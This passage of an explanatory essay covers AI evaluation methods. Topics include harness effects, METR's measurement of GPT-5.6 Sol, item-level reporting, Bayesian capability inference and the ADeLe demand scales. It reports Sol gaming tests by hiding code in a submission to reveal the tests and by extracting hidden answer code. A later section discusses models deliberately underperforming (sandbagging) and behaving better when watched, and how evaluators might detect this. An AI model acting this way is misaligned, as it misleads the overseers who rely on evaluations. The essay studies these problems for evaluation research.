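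The harness may matter as much for other companies' models. Strands Agents, which makes harnesses, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its product, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This claim needs independent confirmation.

The 2023 recommendations would only partly help here. Results for each game could show where Astra struggled in the Standard harness, but someone who combined two sets of instance-level results without knowing which harness produced each would make the same mistake on a larger scale. Evaluators need to report the test conditions with every result. *Evaluation Cards* asks them to report how much results depend on these conditions, and ARC Prize now labels the harness on its leaderboard.

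### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had difficulty measuring GPT-5.6 Sol because it was hard to decide what counts as a success. METR estimates a 50% time horizon, which is like the British institute's measure of task length but uses 50% reliability instead of 80%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

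METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, Sol hid code in an early submission to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

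A model's measured success rate depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at long tasks, with 30 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 30 cases of cheating. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and about 43% (30 out of 70) if the evaluators discard the cheating attempts. METR's estimates varied much more than this, according to a summary by Tabbit.

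| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit for the middle estimate is more than five years of full-time work, so that estimate gives almost no information about how long a task Sol can complete. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the highest estimate is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a reliable measure of what the model can do, according to The Decoder.

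METR normally counts cheating as failure, which suits a customer who needs work done within the rules. This could underestimate a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with programming skill it may not have. Someone worried about AI agents escaping from tests might ignore all three numbers and look at the cheating itself, since an agent that breaks the rules of a test may break other rules.

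METR was right to report all three results, because a single figure would have hidden the problem. Instance-level results would let outsiders apply their own rule or check whether Sol cheated mainly on the longest tasks. But Tabbit says that METR has not published the full task list, the original prompts or all the run records. The problem is unlikely to go away. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned for METR that capabilities relevant to AI research were "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

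### Leaks, costs and the need for summaries

One reason to keep test items private is that they can end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out, and its score will overstate its ability. Burnell and colleagues asked for information about each test item to be public, which could make contamination worse. Some items are also dangerous to publish. A list of correct answers about making pathogens would help the people the test was meant to guard against.

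Evaluators could publish the score and labels for each item but keep the questions secret. Outsiders could then check the averages and try different weights, but they could not invent a new label, as the pharmacist did. ARC Prize instead makes some games public and uses a separate "semi-private" set for its main scores. Evaluators could also generate new items for each test, as Zhou and colleagues did for addition. A model is very unlikely to have memorised the sum of two random 100-digit numbers. For the most dangerous subjects, an auditor could inspect everything in confidence and publish results by category.

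Researchers can also look for signs of contamination. The medical genetics study compared models' accuracy on published questions and on new ones written by experts, and found no detectable difference. This suggests that contamination did not inflate scores on the published questions, though different models made identical errors on the hardest questions, which might reflect overlapping training data.

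Detailed reporting also costs money, because someone has to label the items and repeated runs are expensive. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses at six reasoning settings each, at a total listed cost of about $360,000. A university could rarely afford that. But releasing existing results is much cheaper than making every outsider repeat the test. Burnell and colleagues also accept that the effort should depend on how much harm a failure could do. A company selling a film recommender can reasonably do less than one selling medical advice.

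Ministers and hospital managers cannot read thousands of rows of results. They need summaries, and any summary leaves things out. *Rigor in AI* (2025) gives the example of systems that recommend products. Evaluators can average a system's performance over all ratings, which gives the most active users the most weight, or they can weight each user equally. The two methods may rank different systems first. Barocas, Krones and colleagues point out in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) that breaking results down into categories also involves choices. A developer could choose categories that make its product look good, but publishing the instance-level results would let critics try others.

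Burnell and colleagues would accept averages reported alongside breakdowns. The hospital manager could choose between the two chatbots using a short summary, such as "90% overall, but 5% on dangerous drug combinations", without seeing all 1,000 results.

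## Estimating capabilities from the demands of tasks

A hospital that had both chatbots' results on all 1,000 questions still could not tell how well either would draft a discharge letter, because nobody tested that. It would need to know what each chatbot can do in general and what writing a discharge letter requires.

A benchmark score measures a system's performance on a particular test. It cannot establish the system's capability, which is what the system is able to do across tasks, because the score changes with the mix of questions even when the system stays the same. Researchers can only infer capability. Performance and capability both differ from tendency, which is what a system usually does when it could do several things. For example, a model may be able to write a convincing fraudulent email but nearly always refuse to.

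José Hernández-Orallo, John Burden, Lexin Zhou, Lucy Cheke and colleagues, mostly in Cambridge and Valencia, have tried to infer an AI system's capabilities from its test results. They label each test item with the demands it makes, then work out which capabilities would explain the system's pattern of successes and failures.

### Poor memory or poor navigation

Animal-AI is a simulated arena in which an AI agent looks for food, much as a rat or a crow does in a laboratory. Suppose the food rolls behind a wall and the agent has to get round obstacles to reach it. If the agent fails, it may have forgotten the food it could no longer see, or it may remember the food but be bad at getting round obstacles.

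*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) separates such explanations by comparing tasks with different demands. The paper's example is object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The table shows the reasoning with invented numbers.

| Test | Chance of success if memory is poor | Chance of success if navigation is poor | Result |
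|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden food, obstacles in the way | 18% | 18% | Failure |
| Visible food, obstacles in the way | 90% | 20% | Success |
| Hidden food, clear path | 20% | 90% | Failure |

The first test is no help, because failure is equally likely under both explanations. If memory is the problem, success on the second test is 4.5 times as likely (90% against 20%) and failure on the third is 8 times as likely (80% against 10%). Multiplying these gives 36, so a researcher who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now be about 97% confident that the agent's memory is poor. The average score, one success in three, would not have shown which explanation was more likely.

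Researchers use a measurement layout to apply this reasoning to many tests and several capabilities at once. The layout is a hierarchical Bayesian network, a model in which researchers specify how each feature of a task, such as the distance to the food, combines with each capability to affect the chance of success. A computer then estimates all the capabilities together from one agent's results, along with the uncertainty of each estimate. Researchers can also use the estimates to predict how the agent would do on a new task if they know its demands.

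The accuracy of the estimates depends on the quality of the network. If the researchers left out eyesight, they might blame an agent's failures on poor memory when it could not see the food. Experts also have to design a network for each kind of test and label the items. This is manageable for an arena with walls and food but very slow for a language model that answers questions about law, chemistry and cookery.

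### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaced these specially designed networks with general scales that apply to any written question. Seven of the twenty-five authors listed CFI as an affiliation. Others worked at Microsoft, the Technical University of Valencia and Educational Testing Service, an American organisation that designs exams.

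Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published a revised version in *Nature* on 1 April 2026 under the same title. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the study as led by Cambridge, but Microsoft's *ADeLe* credits Microsoft researchers in collaboration with Princeton and Valencia.

The team started from an existing list of general abilities, based on research into people, animals and AI, and kept those that apply to text. It split some of them further and added scales for knowledge and for other things that make a question hard.

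| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; forming concepts and abstractions; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing the limits of one's knowledge; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Everyday life; natural sciences; applied sciences; formal sciences such as mathematics; social sciences and humanities |
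| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality; volume |

Atypicality measures how unlikely a question is to have appeared in textbooks or online, and the team included it to allow for contamination. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple sums take longer than one and offer more chances for error, but they require no better arithmetic. The team also recorded how hard each question is to answer correctly by guessing. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%, the chance that a random guess is wrong.

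Each of the eighteen scales runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", for very high demand. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

They wanted a level to mean roughly the same thing on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l* − 1) should be able to answer a level *l* question, which is one in 100 for level 3 and one in 10,000 for level 5. They developed the rule from education statistics, and did not test thousands of people on each question.

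For each scale, the researchers wrote a rubric for choosing the level, which describes the ability and each level and gives three example questions per level. They collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks into a set called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate each question against each rubric, reasoning step by step and choosing a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 labels, too many for the team to have written by hand.

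### From a curve to an ability score

The researchers ran fifteen language models on the battery: six from OpenAI, five LLaMA models from Meta, and four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 reasoning model. They then drew a curve for each model on each scale, showing the share of correct answers at each demand level.

Most questions make several demands, so a model might fail a chemistry question because of the logic in it. To reduce this problem, each point on a curve uses only questions whose demands on all other scales are no higher than the level at that point. The level 3 point for natural science, for example, leaves out a question that needs level 3 chemistry and level 4 logic.

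Success usually falls as demand rises. The researchers fitted the points with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a smooth, backward S. The model's ability is roughly the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. Strictly, they used the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number when the model rarely fails the easiest questions. Repeating this for every scale gives an ability profile of eighteen numbers.

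Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions on that curve. Zhou and colleagues point out that including each level 5 question 500 times would lower the model's average to below 40%. Its share of correct answers at level 5 would stay the same, so its curve and ability would too.

The following example is purely illustrative. Suppose a system has ability *a*, a question has demand *d*, and the chance of success is

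P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*a* − *d*)))

where *k* sets the steepness of the curve. The table gives the chances for a system with an ability of 3.

| Demand of the question | Shallow curve (*k* = 0.5) | Medium curve (*k* = 1) | Steep curve (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 38% | 27% | 12% |

The slope shows how well the demand level separates questions the system gets right from those it gets wrong. Someone who knows the demand can predict the result with some confidence on the steep curve, but less well on the shallow one, where other factors matter more and the system often fails easy questions and passes hard ones.

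An ability of 3 therefore does not make level 3 a safe limit. A hospital that wanted 95% success from this system would have to restrict it to questions up to about level 1.5 on the steep curve, and to questions that make almost no demand on the medium curve. Anyone who publishes an ability score for use in deployment should include the slope.

For real questions, a system's abilities must be compared with the question's demands on several scales. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system whose four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question whose demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because its second ability is two levels too low, and its strength on the third scale does not make up for that.

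### What popular benchmarks measure

Labelling the questions also showed what existing tests require. The logical reasoning questions from a civil service exam make considerable demands on most of the other scales too, so a low score does not necessarily mean poor logic. Several tests of reasoning about time cover only a narrow range of difficulty, so they would miss improvements outside it.

The journal version uses this approach to address the long argument over whether language models can reason, in which one side cites high scores on tests with "reasoning" in the description and the other cites low ones. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, for example, scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. The hard problems mostly need level 4 reasoning, and a few need level 5. The model's ability is close to those levels,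 so a modest increase in demand causes a large drop in its score.

Most questions in MATH500, a popular mathematics test, need only level 2 or 3 reasoning, so a high score shows competent reasoning at a moderate level. Other tests become harder by demanding abilities they aren't meant to measure. RIMO, a set of olympiad problems, has one version that requires numerical answers and another that requires proofs. Its creators attributed the lower scores on proofs to weakness in mathematics, but Zhou and colleagues found that the proofs also demanded much more skill in written expression, and that the two versions were graded differently.

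The sensible question is therefore how much a model can reason and at what level it starts to fail. Framing the question this way settles the part of the dispute that came from comparing different kinds of tests. But someone who thinks language models only imitate reasoning could accept every ability score and still disagree about what goes on inside the model.

In the ability profiles, larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason at length were better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Within the LLaMA and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest. A government could use these ability scales to define early-warning milestones, since "level 5 on logical reasoning" is easier to test than "flexible memory".

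### Predicting success on new tasks

An assessor is a program that predicts whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained one for each model, using only each question's eighteen demand levels and how hard its answer is to guess. They compared these assessors with two alternatives based on the question's wording. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small LLaMA model trained further to make the same predictions.

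The table compares the assessors by area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the chance that an assessor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. An assessor that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The scores are averages over the fifteen models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the assessor had to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained LLaMA model |
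|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels did no better than the trained LLaMA model, but excluding the labelling, training took about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for LLaMA. Their main advantage was on unfamiliar material, where word embeddings became useless. Their probabilities were also more accurate, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 11 or 12 for the alternatives.

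An average score of 0.747 still means that the assessor ranks about one pair in four the wrong way round. On new benchmarks, it scored 0.826 for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for the reasoning model o1. The leading models of 2026 all reason at length, so the o1 score is probably the better guide to how well the assessor would work on them. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower score to a shortage of very hard questions, which left the assessor few failures to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a harder battery.

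The journal version also tests a simpler assessor, trained only on GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. It scored 0.729 on familiar tasks, well below the assessor trained on the full set of scales. On new benchmarks it scored 0.699 against the full set's 0.747, less than half the earlier gap. (The captions of two tables in the supplement appear to be swapped, but the figures match the preprint's results for new benchmarks.) So on new benchmarks, where prediction is hardest, a rough rating of difficulty accounts for much of the assessor's success.

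On new benchmarks, six of the nineteen numbers predicted almost as well as all of them, scoring 0.742, so a much shorter list would be enough for someone who wanted only predictions. The best argument for keeping all eighteen scales is that they help to explain failures, and those with little influence on these benchmarks may matter more on others. Hardly any of the questions in these benchmarks tested spatial reasoning or modelling other minds at a high level.

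Other researchers have started to use the scales. *Scales++* (2025) uses sixteen of them to choose a small set of test questions, so that evaluating a model costs less.

### Judging a model together with its predictor

People are poor at predicting these failures. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did only slightly better than chance at guessing which questions GPT-4 would get right. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a benchmark that scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. Before the model sees a question, the assessor must predict whether the model will answer it correctly.

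Another invented example shows why they are scored together. Two chatbots each face 1,000 medical questions. The first gets 900 right, but no assessor can tell which 100 it will get wrong. The second gets only 800 right, but its assessor picks out 700 questions on which it makes just 7 mistakes. A hospital could let the second chatbot answer those 700 and send the other 300 to a pharmacist. If it did the same with the first chatbot, the chatbot would make about 70 mistakes on its 700 questions, even though an ordinary leaderboard would rank it higher.

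*PredictaBoard* supplies models' results on each question in popular datasets, along with some basic assessors, so that researchers can try to build better assessors or make the models themselves more predictable. The demand scales are one possible basis for an assessor. The framework could extend to AI agents and robots.

There is some evidence that rejecting questions in advance works. Zhou and colleagues describe earlier research in which a small language model identified nearly half of the questions a larger one would get wrong, so they could be rejected before the larger model ran. The mistakes it missed would be far too many for advice on drug combinations.

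### A language model as the judge of difficulty

GPT-4o labelled the questions, helped remove faulty ones and grade the answers, and was also one of the fifteen models tested. A critic could reasonably suspect that the method measures what is difficult for GPT-4o.

To check the labels, five people rated a sample of 900, with three people on each, and met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's labels averaged 0.86 against their final ratings, on an index where researchers usually regard 0.7 as good agreement. But all five raters had co-written the paper. The team had revised the rubrics several times while trying them out on people and AI models, so some of the agreement may come from that process. Using outside raters who had never seen the rubrics would have made the test stricter.

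The journal version shows more convincingly that GPT-4o's predictability did not come from labelling its own test. When DeepSeek-V3 did the labelling instead, GPT-4o was still the most predictable model. Agreement with the human ratings fell only to 0.83, and the predictions were almost as good. A much smaller LLaMA model was a noticeably worse labeller.

Individual labels can still be strange. For a question about the results of fertilisation, GPT-4o chose level 4 for knowledge of applied science, while the human raters chose level 0, perhaps because they counted it as natural science. Mistakes like this have little effect across 16,108 questions, but they matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to trust a model with one particular question.

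Filtering the questions makes the results cleaner, but it also makes the battery less like ordinary use, where people ask vague questions and want long replies. The team excluded tasks that have several valid answers or need long ones, and dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two AI graders disagreed about the answers.

### Scales that people chose

Other researchers might have divided ability differently. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every list of abilities reflects a culture, and they expect others to extend theirs. Some of the scales overlap heavily. For example, questions that demand abstraction usually also demand logic.

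On fixed scales, the arrival of a new AI model does not change the scores of old ones. An alternative is to infer capabilities from test results, as psychologists often do when they give many people many tests and use statistics to find the underlying factors. With AI this produces unstable results, because the set of models changes so quickly. One such analysis of language models found three factors, and another soon afterwards found only one.

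The researchers also compared their scales with two existing lists, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify lesson goals. Both lists predicted success much less well than the scales did. But neither was meant for this purpose, and both did worse than the single difficulty rating, so beating them is only weak evidence that these eighteen scales are the right ones.

Ability scores also depend on the battery more than the Llama example suggests. Zhou and colleagues concede in the journal supplement that the choice of questions for each curve depends partly on which demands tend to occur together. They also fit each curve on the assumption that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption as much weight as all the real data combined. This assumption probably matters most for strong models, whose abilities on some scales came out above 5, the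 highest level GPT-4o could assign.

The most capable of the fifteen models, o1, dates from 2024 and answered 84% of the battery correctly. Newer models would presumably fail very few questions, and a curve with hardly any failures cannot show where ability ends. The team proposes a second set of rubrics, from 5 to 10, for the hardest questions, but people would then have to rate questions that almost nobody can answer.

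### Long tasks

The battery consists almost entirely of single questions, and the authors say few of them resemble the work of an AI agent. An agent's task may take hundreds of steps, and mistakes accumulate even if no single step is difficult. A model that succeeds at 96% of steps would complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack only about 27% of the time, if the steps were independent and it could not retry any.

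The volume scale captures some of this, because it rises with the time a person would need. But agents can also notice a mistake and try again, which makes a long task easier than the calculation suggests, or they may miss an early mistake that ruins everything after it. Two tasks of equal length could differ enormously in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. Researchers would probably need a new scale for this and many long tasks to test it on, and each attempt at a long task costs far more than a single answer.

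Measurement layouts were first used for agents moving around an arena, so they may suit agents better than the general scales do. A researcher could include the ability to recover from errors as a separate capability, but this would again require experts to design each network.

### Failing on purpose

All of these methods assume that the system is trying to do well. A model might do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, perhaps because training had given it a reason to avoid looking dangerous. A correct answer to a hard question is good evidence of ability, unless the model guessed or remembered it, but a wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

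Demand levels would reveal a clumsy attempt to underperform on purpose. If a model did well in physics but failed level 1 chemistry questions as often as level 4 ones, evaluators should be suspicious. A more careful model could answer everything up to level 2 and fail most questions above it, producing a curve like that of an honest but weak model.

The scales are also too broad to reveal a small gap. The scale for knowledge of natural science covers everything from astronomy to ecology, so a model that hid only its knowledge of pathogens could keep nearly the same score. Evaluators can't rule this out from the answers alone. They could read the model's private reasoning, or train it further on the suspect subject and see whether its score rises implausibly fast. Both methods require access that companies have only recently begun to give outsiders.

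### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Even a perfect ability profile would leave out much of what matters for safety. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so widely because the model often cheated, and no amount of information about its programming ability would have shown how often. Conversely, a highly capable model might be safe to use if it reliably stayed within its instructions.

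Zhou and colleagues invite other researchers to add scales for tendencies and values. One of the paper's secondary authors, who admits to being somewhat biased in the method's favour, calls this extension particularly exciting in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The author thinks such scales could help with evaluations of alignment and of control (keeping a model safe even if it works against its developers).

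Tendencies will be harder to put on a scale than abilities. More ability always helps a model pass a test, but too much caution can make it useless to a user, as it would if a chatbot refused every medical question. Researchers would also need to grade situations by something other than difficulty. To study cheating, for example, they could vary how easy it is to cheat and how hard the honest solution is, and plot how often the model cheats at each level.

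Such a curve could be informative, but it would depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. A system that knows it is being watched can easily behave better, although knowing this does not let it solve problems beyond its ability.
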